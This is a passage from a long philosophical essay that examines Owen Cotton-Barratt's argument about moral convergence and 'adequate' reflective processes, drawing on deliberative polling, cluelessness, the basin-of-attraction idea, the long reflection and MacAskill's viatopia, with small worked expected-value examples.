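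None of these surveys measures how much anyone reflected, and four decades of them can't refute Smith's claim about the longer course of history. But they make it hard to claim that trade, travel and better communication are enough to produce moral agreement.

### A weekend of discussion

Discussion between opponents is a more direct attempt to supply what else is needed. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask randomly chosen people for their opinions, give them time to discuss the issues, and then ask again. In a large American poll called America in One Room, organisers brought together 523 registered voters from 47 states for a long weekend to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. Another 844 people answered the same questions but stayed at home.

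The voters rated 49 policy proposals, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of them (Stanford News, 2021). After the weekend, the two parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and significantly closer on 19. If discussion had only unsettled people, their views might have shifted in various directions instead. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the changes as large and report that hostility between the parties also fell.

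This is the best evidence here that discussion can bring opponents together, but two parties can move closer and still be far apart. If Democrats' average support for a proposal fell from 9 to 8 out of 10 while Republicans' rose from 1 to 3, the gap would shrink only from 8 points to 5.

The proposals were also about policy. People who want the same things can disagree about immigration because they expect different consequences, and learning the facts will then bring them together without changing what they ultimately care about. Stanford News reports that attitudes shifted as participants learned how a proposal would affect other people in the room. Learning this could have corrected factual mistakes or led people to care about someone they had previously ignored. The second kind of change is closer to moral convergence, but it works through sympathy for a person who is present, and animals,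 future people and digital minds can't be present.

The changes in opinion may not have lasted either. PolicyEd (2022) assumes in a discussion question that participants eventually went back to their old views, but also says they were more likely to take part in civic life in the long run.

People may have conformed to the other participants that weekend out of politeness, or they may have conformed once they were home, where friends, family and news programmes mostly reflected their old opinions. They may also have done both. To find out, researchers would have to keep people away from both groups after the discussion and see which opinions they kept.

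### Why people agree

The same agreement can have very different causes, and these matter for the long run because some would last and others wouldn't.

| Explanation | What should increase agreement | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Time, skill and good arguments | Very little, apart from better arguments |
| Shared economic conditions | Similar levels of wealth and security | Conditions that become different again |
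| Conformity | Contact with people whose approval matters | Separation, or a new set of companions |
| Shared practical needs | Common problems, such as hunger or crime | Solving the problems |

Better reasoning surely explains some agreement. Freivogel's agents moved closer to each other just by making their own views more coherent, without any contact. But if better reasoning were the main explanation, these philosophers, who reason for a living, should agree more about moral theory than they do, and their agreement should grow over time. A defender of convergence can repeat Parfit's point that non-religious ethics is young, and add that its hardest questions are the last to be settled. That may be true, but then no survey of present disagreement could count against convergence.

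Economic conditions partly explain the pattern among countries, since wealth goes with similar values. They don't explain why similar growth has had such different effects across regions.

Conformity fits several of the findings. Countries have become more like their neighbours while the world as a whole has grown more varied. Countries whose citizens agree with each other also tend to have values further from those of the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians have come to agree about divorce and abortion, while people in China and Ghana have formed a consensus around different values. If people agreed mainly because they had found the right answer, we would expect the countries with the most internal agreement to resemble each other. But people may learn good arguments as well as habits from their neighbours, so regional agreement doesn't prove conformity.

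Cotton-Barratt should worry most about the possibility that shared practical needs explain present moral agreement. If people now agree largely for instrumental reasons, as Forethought argues, their values should diverge once their basic needs are met, because they will be freer to pursue what they care about for its own sake.

The national surveys offer weak evidence of this. When researchers plot countries by their values, poorer countries lie close together and richer ones are more scattered. Poor societies may resemble each other because they face the same dangers, while richer ones have more freedom to differ. But the pattern could have other causes, such as the long separate histories of the countries that are now rich. The differences among today's rich countries are also about matters like divorce and obedience, not about how best to use a galaxy.

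If the hint is right, agreement today is a poor guide to the decisions that may determine most of the future's value. A civilisation able to settle other galaxies would already have met nearly all the needs that now give people a reason to agree.

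## Whether adequate processes can be treated as equivalent now

Careful people may well never agree about what to do with distant galaxies, and Cotton-Barratt's argument allows for this. His practical advice needs only premise 4\*, that people today are roughly indifferent between adequate processes. Suppose one group could found a world parliament and another a federation of independent cultures. If nobody can say which would do better, someone who wants a great future can help with either, even if the two would fill the universe with very different things.

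Cotton-Barratt supports the premise mostly by reporting his own intuitions. He isn't too worried that every human except his present self would be like a paperclipper to him, though he admits this isn't a carefully reasoned argument. In his post on convergence, he adds that he currently has little reason to prefer an imperfect world shaped by his future self's values to one shaped by another reasonable person's.

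### What "adequate" means

If every adequate process will reach a great future, and great futures are all about equally good, as Cotton-Barratt thinks, premise 4\* is true almost by definition. But this doesn't help anyone choose between real institutions, because they would still have to find out which institutions are adequate.

The premise is useful only if people can test whether a process is adequate before they know how the future turns out. For example, a process might pass if it encourages people to seek the truth and look for mistakes in the process itself, and if it protects minorities. Some processes that pass will probably still fail to lead to a great future, so they may not all have equally good prospects.

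The test also needs some moral content, because a thoughtful paperclipper could pass a purely procedural one. Premise 4\* is easiest to believe when the required content is so detailed that few processes pass. If a process has to start from a detailed moral theory, those that pass will be very similar, and it is easy to be indifferent between them. Many more will pass if they only have to start with a dislike of suffering and some respect for other people, but they may lead to very different outcomes.

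### Five processes

Indifference also achieves much less than convergence would. Suppose that five processes pass the test. One of them would reach a future worth 1, and each of the others would reach a future worth 0.05, but nobody can tell which is which. Each process then has an expected value of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

People should be indifferent between the five processes, even though whichever one they choose will probably fail. They should be just as indifferent if all five would succeed or if all five would fail.

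| What the five processes would reach | Expected value of each | Chance of a great future | Gain from learning which is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reach 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| One reaches 1, the others 0.05 | 0.24 | 20% | 0.76 |
| All reach 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% | 0 |

Premise 4\* can still support Cotton-Barratt's choice of target. If a world without any of these processes would be worth 0.01, all five are far better than having none. But the target is worth less than it would be if the processes converged on a great future. Raising the chance of getting one of them by a percentage point adds about 0.0099 if all five would succeed, but only 0.0023 if only one would. Someone dividing their time between this work and preventing extinction needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, and they can't learn that from indifference between the processes.

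A future worth 0.05 as much as the best one could still be a wonderful place to live, and a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of such futures as barren. Even our world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

Further research can also be useful even if we are indifferent between the processes now. If researchers could rule out two of the four bad processes, the expected value of choosing among the remaining three would rise from 0.24 to about 0.37. If all five processes were sure to agree, this research would have no value.

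People might try to avoid the choice by giving each process a fifth of the universe. If value is proportional to resources and the processes don't trade, the result is certain to be worth 0.24. The expected value is the same as before, but the chance of a great future falls from 20% to zero. Moral trade could improve on this, but only if the five processes had sufficiently different goals.

### Equally good or impossible to compare

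Someone who can't say which of two processes is better may think they are equally good, or may be unable to compare them at all. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2021) gives the example of choosing between studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher. People sometimes call such options incomparable, meaning that neither seems at least as good as the other.

Philosophers use a small improvement to tell the two cases apart. Suppose a student has no preference between law and philosophy, and then the law school offers her an extra $100. If the two careers were exactly equal before, law should now be better, so if she still has no preference, they weren't equal.

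In the five-process example, the options pass this test for equality. If one process becomes slightly less likely to collapse, so that its expected value rises from 0.240 to 0.241, people should choose it. But slightly better archives in a world parliament wouldn't change the minds of most people comparing it with a federation of cultures. They don't know how to compare the two, so they aren't indifferent between them.

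Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that this test can't distinguish incomparable options from options that "better than" is too vague to rank. The student may also have only a rough idea of how good each career would be, with an error much larger than $100. On any of these explanations, she doesn't know that the careers are equally good.

This matters to someone who might switch projects. Suppose a campaigner supports a parliament with a strong safeguard against coups. She switches to the federation, which seems no worse, and later to a parliament without the safeguard, which seems no worse than the federation. Neither switch looked like a mistake, but she ends up with something clearly worse than she started with. If all the options had been equal apart from the safeguard, she would have noticed the loss at one of the switches.

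### Two kinds of cluelessness

Ordinary choices also raise the question of whether people can treat unknown long-term effects as equal. Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children might have a murderous dictator among their descendants. But not helping could lead to the same result in the same way. In such cases, which she calls simple, Greaves thinks that one should give the matching possibilities equal probability, so that they cancel out when one calculates expected value.

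In complex cases, there are reasons to expect one option to have much better long-term effects and different reasons to expect the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that prevents malaria by giving out bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so their conclusions aren't equally likely just because the debate is unsettled.

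There is little reason to doubt Premise 4\* in some simple choices between adequate processes. Two assemblies might, for example, have the same rules and pick their members from the same population by separate lotteries. One may produce a great future and the other a mediocre one, but for every reason to expect the first to do better, there is an equally plausible reason to expect the second to do better.

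A large assembly would represent more moral views than a small council of philosophers and might be harder for one faction to capture, but the council could follow longer arguments and might notice mistakes that most voters would miss. Nobody knows how to weigh these different kinds of reasons against each other, but that doesn't mean they cancel out. Most of the interesting choices between processes are probably like this.

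*Cluelessness* also helps explain why ignorance alone doesn't give each of the five processes a one-in-five chance of being the good one. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that its cover has a single colour. Red seems to have a 50% chance if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but a 10% chance if we list ten colours.

The same thing can happen with processes. Suppose three of the five are slightly different parliaments, one is a council and one is a federation. Someone who gives each type an equal chance of containing the good process will give the council and the federation a one-in-three chance each, and each parliament a one-in-nine chance. The expected value is then about 0.37 for the council or the federation and 0.16 for each parliament, so this person is no longer indifferent between the five processes, despite having learned nothing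 new about them.

Greaves thinks some restricted form of equal treatment must still be right, since everyone relies on it for coin tosses and medical trials. She grants that nobody knows exactly how to state it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, even the choice between the two assemblies may be less safe than it looks.

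### Acting without a comparison

For complex cases, Greaves explores the idea that a rational person should have a set of probability estimates instead of one. For example, a person who considers two estimates reasonable and can't choose between them would hold both.

| Option | Expected value on the first estimate | Expected value on the second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 0.30 | 0.20 |
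| Slightly improved assembly | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Council | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| No adequate process | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The improved assembly is better than the original on both estimates, but neither version is better than the council on both, so a small improvement doesn't settle the choice between the assembly and the council.

Greaves compares several rules for deciding what to do in this position. A liberal rule permits any option unless some other option beats it on every estimate, so the person could choose either the improved assembly or the council. A restrictive rule forbids any option that some other option beats on even one estimate, so here it forbids everything. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether each disputed option is permissible. Greaves finds the third rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. When we know two options are equally good,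 we don't feel the same discomfort and happily pick one at random.

She isn't sure the discomfort reveals anything deep, because choosing a job or a degree course often involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people manage to decide.

The last row of the table matters most for Cotton-Barratt's purposes because, on both estimates, the assembly and the council are far better than having no adequate process. So someone who can't compare the two can still reasonably work towards having one of them. His conclusion can therefore hold without indifference between adequate processes, as long as every reasonable estimate ranks them all well above the alternatives. But someone who can't compare the assembly and the council can't treat the choice between them as unimportant, since on each estimate one is much better than the other.

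### Reasons to prefer some processes

One commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post about convergence gave several reasons why people might not be indifferent between processes. People's views after reflection may depend on their present views, culture and background. Suppose Maya thinks a process that starts from her own culture has a 30% chance of reaching the future she would want after ideal reflection, and a process from a distant culture has a 10% chance. If success is worth 1 and failure 0.05 in both cases, the expected values by her standards are 0.335 and 0.145, so she should prefer the first process.

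If moral realism is false, and what is good for the future depends on what Maya would want, starting near her present views is an advantage. If moral realism is true, starting there helps only if her views are closer to the truth than other people's. She presumably thinks they are, but people in the distant culture think the same about theirs.

The views people reach may also be partly selfish. After reflecting for a long time, Maya might still care more about her own family than about strangers, and strangers running a process are unlikely to give her family the same priority. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he might prefer some outcomes for such personal reasons. His argument takes an impartial point of view, so this doesn't count against premise 4\*, but it is a reason to expect that the people who actually choose between processes won't be indifferent.

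Finally, the commenter pointed out that people who never agree could still get close to what they want by bargaining, and some could get it by winning a competition for control. Maya might therefore prefer a process that enforces bargains, or one in which people like her start with a lot of power. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had assumed the possible futures would look much the same without convergence, but that they should probably look quite different.

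### Discounting worlds without agreement

Cotton-Barratt has a separate reason for not worrying much about divergence. He gives a 40% chance that individuals would end up with significantly different values, but says people should heavily discount this possibility when making decisions. If it is true, what other people eventually want won't be close to what he eventually wants, and even he might reach different values tomorrow than he would today. A saved world is then much less likely to be close to his ideal, so there is less to gain from saving it.

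The size of the discount depends on how well things would go without agreement. Suppose an adequate process is worth 1 in the 60% of cases where humans agree. If it is worth only 0.05 in the other 40%, the cases without agreement contain about 3% of the total expected value. If it is worth 0.24, as in the five-process example, they contain 14%. If bargaining raises its value to 0.55, they contain 27%, which is too much to ignore.

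The commenter also objected that this is a case of "logical risk", which is harder for decision theory to handle than ordinary risk. A rolled die really could land in different ways, but whether ideal reflection would lead people to the same values may be more like whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. The answer is fixed, and both possibilities seem open only because we don't know it. If people would diverge, there may be no possible world in which neglecting divergence would have turned out well. Cotton-Barratt called this a great point.

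The objection doesn't show that the discount is wrong. People can sensibly bet on whether a conjecture is true, and they usually treat their uncertainty about it like any other. A further difficulty is that the discount uses the same scale to value a world where people agree after reflection and one where they don't. If they don't agree, what counts as valuable may depend on whose reflection we use, so it isn't obvious that 0.05 in one case means a twentieth of 1 in the other.

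The discount also can't by itself make people indifferent between processes. Maya's choice of process matters only if adequate processes disagree, so any reason to prefer one in that case is a reason to prefer it overall, however unlikely disagreement is. The discount affects only how much effort the choice deserves.

Suppose an adequate process is equally likely to be Maya's own culture's or the distant one's. She can either raise the chance of an adequate process or shift some of the chance from the distant culture's process to her own. As before, a world with no adequate process is worth 0.01.

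| What Maya does | Gain if the processes certainly disagree | Gain if there is a 60% chance that they agree on a great future |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of getting an adequate process by one percentage point | 0.0023 | 0.0069 |
| Shifts one percentage point from the distant culture's process to her own | 0.0019 | 0.0008 |

With a 60% chance of agreement, getting an adequate process is about nine times as valuable as getting the right one, so she can reasonably be roughly indifferent about which adequate process she gets. If disagreement is certain, the two are almost equally valuable. Premise 4\* therefore depends more on convergence than it first seems to. When people have some reason to prefer one process, they can ignore that reason only if they also think there is a good chance that the processes would agree.

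### Seeking power

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should act mainly on the possibility that reflection leads to broad agreement, because people can do more good if it does. They therefore reject the conclusion that people should seek as much power as possible, which might be the most effective way for someone to improve the future by their own standards if people would never agree about what is best.

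First, suppose that almost nobody would agree. A person starts with a billionth of all global power, and the future is on course to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be if she had all the power. She seeks power throughout her life and increases her share a hundredfold. The future is then worth a millionth of what it could be, so she has gained about one part in a million.

This calculation is rather favorable to power-seeking because it assumes the whole value of the future rises in proportion to her power. At the start, the future is worth ten times her share of power, perhaps because other people produce some of what she values. If she gained value only from the extra power itself, her gain would be about one part in ten million.

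Suppose that a reasonably large fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems would reach the same moral view and act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the expected value of the future is 10% of the value of the best feasible future. They ask whether a person who devoted her life to the problem could raise the chance of survival by more than one in 100,000, or raise that 10% by more than one in a million.

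Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million, which matches the gain from seeking power. Raising the value of a surviving future by one in a million would add 0.8 parts in a million. The two authors think a person could do better. For example, raising the chance of survival by one in 10,000 would add ten parts in a million. She should then choose this work unless she thinks a lack of agreement is more than ten times as likely as broad agreement, which means a probability above 91% if these are the only two possibilities.

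The argument is much less clear for someone who is already very powerful. Suppose a political leader has one ten-thousandth of all global power and could increase it tenfold. If the value of the future by her standards equals her share of power, she would gain 0.0009 in the case without agreement. To gain as much with broad agreement, she would have to raise the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points. She might be able to do that, but it isn't obvious. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion may not hold for people who can enormously multiply their power, and such people may have the most influence on which process takes control.

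The calculation also leaves out what happens if many people follow the same reasoning and seek power. Power is a share of a fixed total, so they can't all have a hundred times as much. Most of their efforts will cancel out, and they may damage institutions they all would have wanted to keep.

The essay gives another, much more debatable reason to focus on the case with broad agreement. MacAskill thinks he would be more likely to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale if broad agreement is possible. Without it, his values after reflection would probably be closer to common sense, so he would lose less if other people used the distant galaxies for something else. Someone who expects to want as many galaxies as possible in either case can't use this argument.

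### Handing the decision on

A person who gains great power might also choose not to impose their own views. Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, argues that people who might gain enormous influence by developing very advanced AI should make this choice. He thinks they should prevent catastrophe and then pass the question of what to do with the universe to some healthy process that allows moral growth, rather than permanently impose the moral opinions of a company, a country or even the whole of humanity today. He asks the reader to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago.

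The Roman example has the same weakness as other arguments from past mistakes, since we judge Roman morals by our own. But Soares also says that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. This is a better reason because it doesn't depend on moral realism. Someone who expects to change her mind for reasons she would accept should avoid making her present opinions permanent.

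Soares goes further and says that it shouldn't matter who does the job. In a footnote, he guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would lead to the same or nearly the same result as extrapolating the wishes of all humanity, perhaps because his extrapolated self would simply decide to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes. Two people with different moral views could therefore produce the same future without ever coming to agree, provided each would hand the decision to the same process.

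This gives some support to premise 4\*, but only for people who would hand over the decision. Soares expects that anyone competent enough to develop advanced AI without causing a disaster will also tend to be willing to give up control afterwards. He adds that, as far as he knows, all serious researchers on the problem are trying to avoid imposing their own values. However, these researchers are a small group with many shared assumptions, and people who say they would give up power may not do so once they have it. Someone who took power by force would be even less likely to give it up.

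The people who hand over the decision must also agree on what to hand it to. A critic in the comments compares human values to train lines that share a track for a while and then separate. The shared route could continue in several ways, none of them neutral. Someone has to choose a method of extrapolation, as Carlsmith also argued about reflection, and that person would still influence the outcome.

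A defender of the post replied that Soares only wants to avoid favouring the views of whoever happens to be in charge over other people's views, including those they would develop later. The defender also expected people to agree about serious matters such as slavery, and thought they could settle many other differences by living differently. This answers the critic where people mainly want different lives for themselves, but it doesn't help much if they disagree about which kinds of minds should fill the universe, because the method of extrapolation could then determine most of the future's value.

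Soares also prefers some methods to others. He rejects an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future as unrealistic, and thinks people should take as much time as they need once the danger of catastrophe has passed.

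## Whether a good process would last, and how to aim for one

Better decision-making today helps the far future only if the improvement lasts. Most improvements don't last, and nobody can predict what a new constitution will lead to in ten thousand years. Cotton-Barratt thinks good reflective governance may be an exception because it would tend to keep itself going.

### Why a good process might last

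He describes it as a basin of attraction, a set of conditions that a system tends not to leave once it enters. Human extinction is the clearest example, which is why Maxipok's supporters can hope to affect the very long run by preventing it. Good reflective governance might be another, because people who make good decisions about most things should also choose their successors well. They would want their successors to be at least as well equipped as they are, and would watch for traps that could end the process.

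A simple model illustrates how this could work. Suppose each process eventually hands over to a successor, and an outside observer scores every process from 0 to 1. A process that scores above 0.5 can recognise and choose a slightly better successor, while one that scores below 0.5 makes enough mistakes that its successor is slightly worse. At each handover, the score's distance from 0.5 grows by a fifth, until the score reaches 0 or 1.

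| Score at the start | After 5 handovers | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Processes that start at 0.49 and 0.51 are hard to tell apart for several handovers, but after 22 handovers the first has fallen to 0 and the second has reached 1. Starting well above the threshold also helps. If bad luck takes 0.1 off the score at the first handover, a process that started at 0.55 drops to 0.46 and keeps falling, while one that started at 0.70 drops to 0.64 and recovers.

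The model leaves out disasters that could end even an excellent process. If each handover carries a 1% risk of such a disaster, about 37% of processes survive a hundred handovers, and about one in 23,000 survives a thousand. If the risk starts at 1% but halves with each handover, about 98% survive indefinitely. So a good process has to keep reducing this risk as well as improving its decisions.

The model assumes that a threshold exists, but there isn't much evidence for one. Cotton-Barratt himself says that humanity doesn't seem to have reached good reflective governance, at least not robustly, so there is no past case to study.

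### Bad processes can last too

A thoughtful paperclipper would also choose its successor carefully. It would want one at least as good at making paperclips, and would guard against anything that might divert later generations from the task. Cotton-Barratt admits this, and he doesn't expect a world to escape the rule of a paperclipper or a misguided reflective dictatorship. He thinks most such worlds would end up as "fine" or "bad" futures in his sketch.

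This problem is hard to see in the model because a single score covers both a process's skill and its aims. The argument about successors gives a reason to expect only skill to improve. Aims will improve too only if something about the process makes it question them.

A good process might even be less stable than a bad one, because it has to keep its answers to fundamental questions open to revision, and a persuasive argument could lead it into a mistake. Suppose a good process has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning into a bad one at each handover, while a bad process has a one-in-10,000 chance of turning into a good one. In the long run, good processes would be in charge only about 9% of the time, whichever kind came first. Cotton-Barratt expects both kinds to be much more stable than this, in which case the important question is which one gets established first.

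He made this point himself in a March 2025 entry in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, describing the situation as a sort of race to get a good process steering before a bad one. Takeovers by AI systems and by small groups of people are both ways to lose the race, though he notes that a takeover could still lead to a good process.

### Missing and surplus ingredients

Nobody knows exactly what a process needs to end up in the good basin. Cotton-Barratt is more worried about leaving something out than about putting in too much, because a good reflective process can separate what is important from what isn't. Later generations can drop a pointless ceremony that the founders included, but they may never have a reason to develop concern for animals if the founders left it out.

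He makes an exception for "cancerous" ingredients, which could distort the process from within. A rule against criticising the founders, for example, would prevent people from discovering that the rule was a mistake.

The asymmetry seems right for methods and procedures, but less convincing for values. Suppose the founders of a society include a love of paperclips for their own sake along with everything that really matters. Reflection might not remove this love, because it needn't conflict with any fact or with the society's other values. If value is linear in resources, a society that spends half its resources on paperclips loses about half the value it could have achieved. Including every value that might matter therefore carries a risk too.

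### How wide is the basin?

Cotton-Barratt's intuition is that the good basin is "not vanishingly narrow". Wei Dai is much less sure, and explains why in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that a corrigible AI system (one that accepts correction) needn't start with a perfect grasp of what its overseer wants. A rough grasp is enough for it to know that the overseer would like it to improve, so many starting points lead to the same place.

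Dai points out that the overseer may also be wrong about his own values. He may misjudge particular moral questions, for example by giving too much weight to a contemporary ideology. Other mistakes may affect how his views change. He may not want to hear arguments against his beliefs, admire people for being certain, or choose advisers who agree with him. He may also make innocent mistakes in new situations, such as altering his own mind in a way he can't undo. A system that faithfully helps this overseer will end up with good values only if there is also a broad basin around the values he would be right to have.

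A commenter replied that the basin is probably very thin in some dimensions and very thick in others. A process that started with many wrong opinions could still recover if it had sound methods for finding mistakes, because it could then remove errors faster than it introduced them. The commenter also thought it was harder to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about specific moral questions.

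A process is much more likely to be in the basin if it can fix some of its flaws later. If it has to start out good enough in ten independent respects, with an 80% chance in each, it has an 11% chance of being in the basin. If only three of the ten have to be good enough at the start and it can fix the rest later, the chance is 51%.

Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough in the respects that matter. He thought that, at a generous estimate, the equivalent of three full-time people were studying, in relation to AI risk, what good philosophical reasoning is and which preferences should shape our later ones. Unless that changed, he expected things to go well only if the basin happened to be thick in every dimension.

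Another commenter on his post described a possible slippery slope. People and an AI system influence each other for generations, and the people alive at each step approve of the next. They could still end up somewhere we would rightly reject, such as a world where everyone stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains and does nothing else. Stability and the approval of everyone involved are not much evidence that a process is good.

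*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues, more hopefully, that an AI designed to learn human values will converge on them if it starts close enough. But this argument is mainly about whether an AI would learn what humans value, while Dai doubts whether humans would correct their own values, with or without such an AI.

### Two horizons

Founding a process now would be risky if the basin may be narrow and nobody knows what belongs in it. Cotton-Barratt uses two horizons to explain when people should try to found one.

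The planning horizon is how far ahead people can ordinarily make sensible plans for specific events. It depends on the subject, but he imagines it as usually less than twenty years away. The foresight horizon is much further off, perhaps up to a thousand years. Beyond it, people usually can't meaningfully predict the effects of their actions, unless they have a strong reason to think something will persist. Both horizons could come much closer if technology starts to change faster.

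He wants the world to enter the good basin after the planning horizon but before the foresight horizon. If it enters too late, people today can't predictably help. But trying to enter within the next twenty years would mean choosing a design while important ingredients may still be missing, and a flawed design could be permanent.

For now, he would rather improve the background conditions that make a good process more likely. He lists truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action across society, and technical tools that support them. He also recommends studying what good reflective governance might look like, so that whoever eventually has to choose is less likely to choose badly by accident. He is sceptical of most other attempts to influence events beyond the foresight horizon, because anything else that lasts that long may prevent later generations from reconsidering.

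Whether to wait depends on how likely a bad process is to take over in the meantime. Suppose a design chosen today has a 30% chance of being adequate, and ten more years of study would raise that to 60%. If a bad process has a 5% chance of taking over each year, waiting gives a 36% chance of success, which is slightly better than choosing today. If the annual risk is 10%, waiting gives only 21%. The options are equally good at an annual risk of about 6.7%. Cotton-Barratt's advice therefore assumes that bad processes are not too close to taking over, or that people can hold them off without first setting up a good one.

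A middle course is to extend Williams's idea of expiring laws to whole institutions, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

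An expiry date works only if the people in charge respect it, and they will be most tempted to ignore it if the institution has made them very powerful. An expiry date is still better than a permanent commitment, because anyone who wants to keep the institution has to make the case for it again.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed something similar to good reflective governance. As the EA Forum entry *Long reflection* describes it, humanity would first reduce existential risk to an acceptable level. It would then spend a long time working out what is valuable before starting any ambitious and possibly irreversible project, such as settling space. Ord suggested centuries or more for this reflection, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

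MacAskill described the long reflection in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He imagined ten billion people debating what matters for 10,000 years, which is only 0.001% of a future that lasts a billion years. They would commit in advance only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more intelligence, more empathy and better knowledge of the world.

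Cotton-Barratt says his idea is close to this one, but he avoids the name because reflection may not be a separate phase. People might keep reflecting into the deep future as new questions, some of them local, come up.

The economist Robin Hanson strongly objected to the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argued that irreversible change is a normal part of life. Many small choices influence each other, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously difficult to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic does, and he thinks this would amount to a world government.

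He also thinks the pause might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block it. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the long reflection could become a basin of its own, in which people endlessly discuss what to do with the universe without acting.

One reply was that the long reflection needn't stop ordinary change. People could make many changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, as long as these were reversible in principle and a commitment to truth-seeking still guided the world's long-term direction. Hanson answered that if one ignores how hard a choice is to reverse, hardly anything is irreversible except extinction. This is a good answer to the reply as stated, but a more practical rule would be to delay only the few decisions that affect most of the future's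 value, such as who owns other galaxies. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

Even a narrow pause would be hard to enforce when people have strong selfish reasons to break it. A commenter gave the example of a treatment that stops ageing. It would change society permanently, but it is hard to imagine people agreeing to die at 120 for the next thousand years while philosophers decide whether the treatment is a good thing. A pause would be easier to enforce for distant galaxies, because few people now want anything from them.

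Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether humanity could reach and sustain a long reflection, and whether it would then find the best future. Lukas Gloor, in an earlier article that MichaelA quotes, responds to an argument sometimes made for preventing extinction, that our descendants can then decide carefully what to do. He worries more about worlds that pass a point of no return before careful and compassionate people have control, because such people would avoid most of the terrible futures anyway.

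### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of a viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines this as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. People lost in the wilderness may similarly not know where they should end up, but they can still see that they should climb to higher ground and look around. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, and it needn't take long, because advanced AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

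MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with "protopianism", which deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopians have usually been wrong in ways that were obvious to their descendants. He also thinks protopians will struggle if superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain) creates many huge problems at once, because they will have no way to decide which matter most.

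He suggests that a viatopia would have things that are useful whatever a society is aiming for, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. He says the list is provisional.

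In a note to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. This is demanding. He has put the expected value of a future that avoids catastrophe at only 5–10% of what it could be, so a viatopia's would have to be at least five to ten times as high. The definition also has the same weakness as Cotton-Barratt's "adequate", because it sets a standard for a society's prospects but gives no way to tell whether a society meets it.

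In the comments, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's wilderness example is part of an answer, since it is often easier to see what would be useful than where to go. This answer is convincing for wealth, knowledge and peace, but less so for public debate in which better arguments win, because people disagree about which arguments are better. Wei Dai made this objection and added that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thought a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough that everyone accepted it.

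Another commenter, Simon, suggested that markets might be the best viatopia if governments prevent monopolies and tax activities that harm others. Ord replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off, which can be true while billions live in poverty. Simon agreed that redistribution was important, but still thought it was better to start from existing institutions than from scratch.

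*Liberalism Forever* (2026) also defends existing institutions. It argues that longtermists have neglected many classic arguments for markets and democracy, and that economics, law and political science tend to make bad futures look less likely. Its two examples are viatopia and the long reflection. If this is right, the best available process may be a more durable version of an existing one. The paper doesn't claim certainty, though, and it warns against complacency.

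### Aiming at the target or improving the ship

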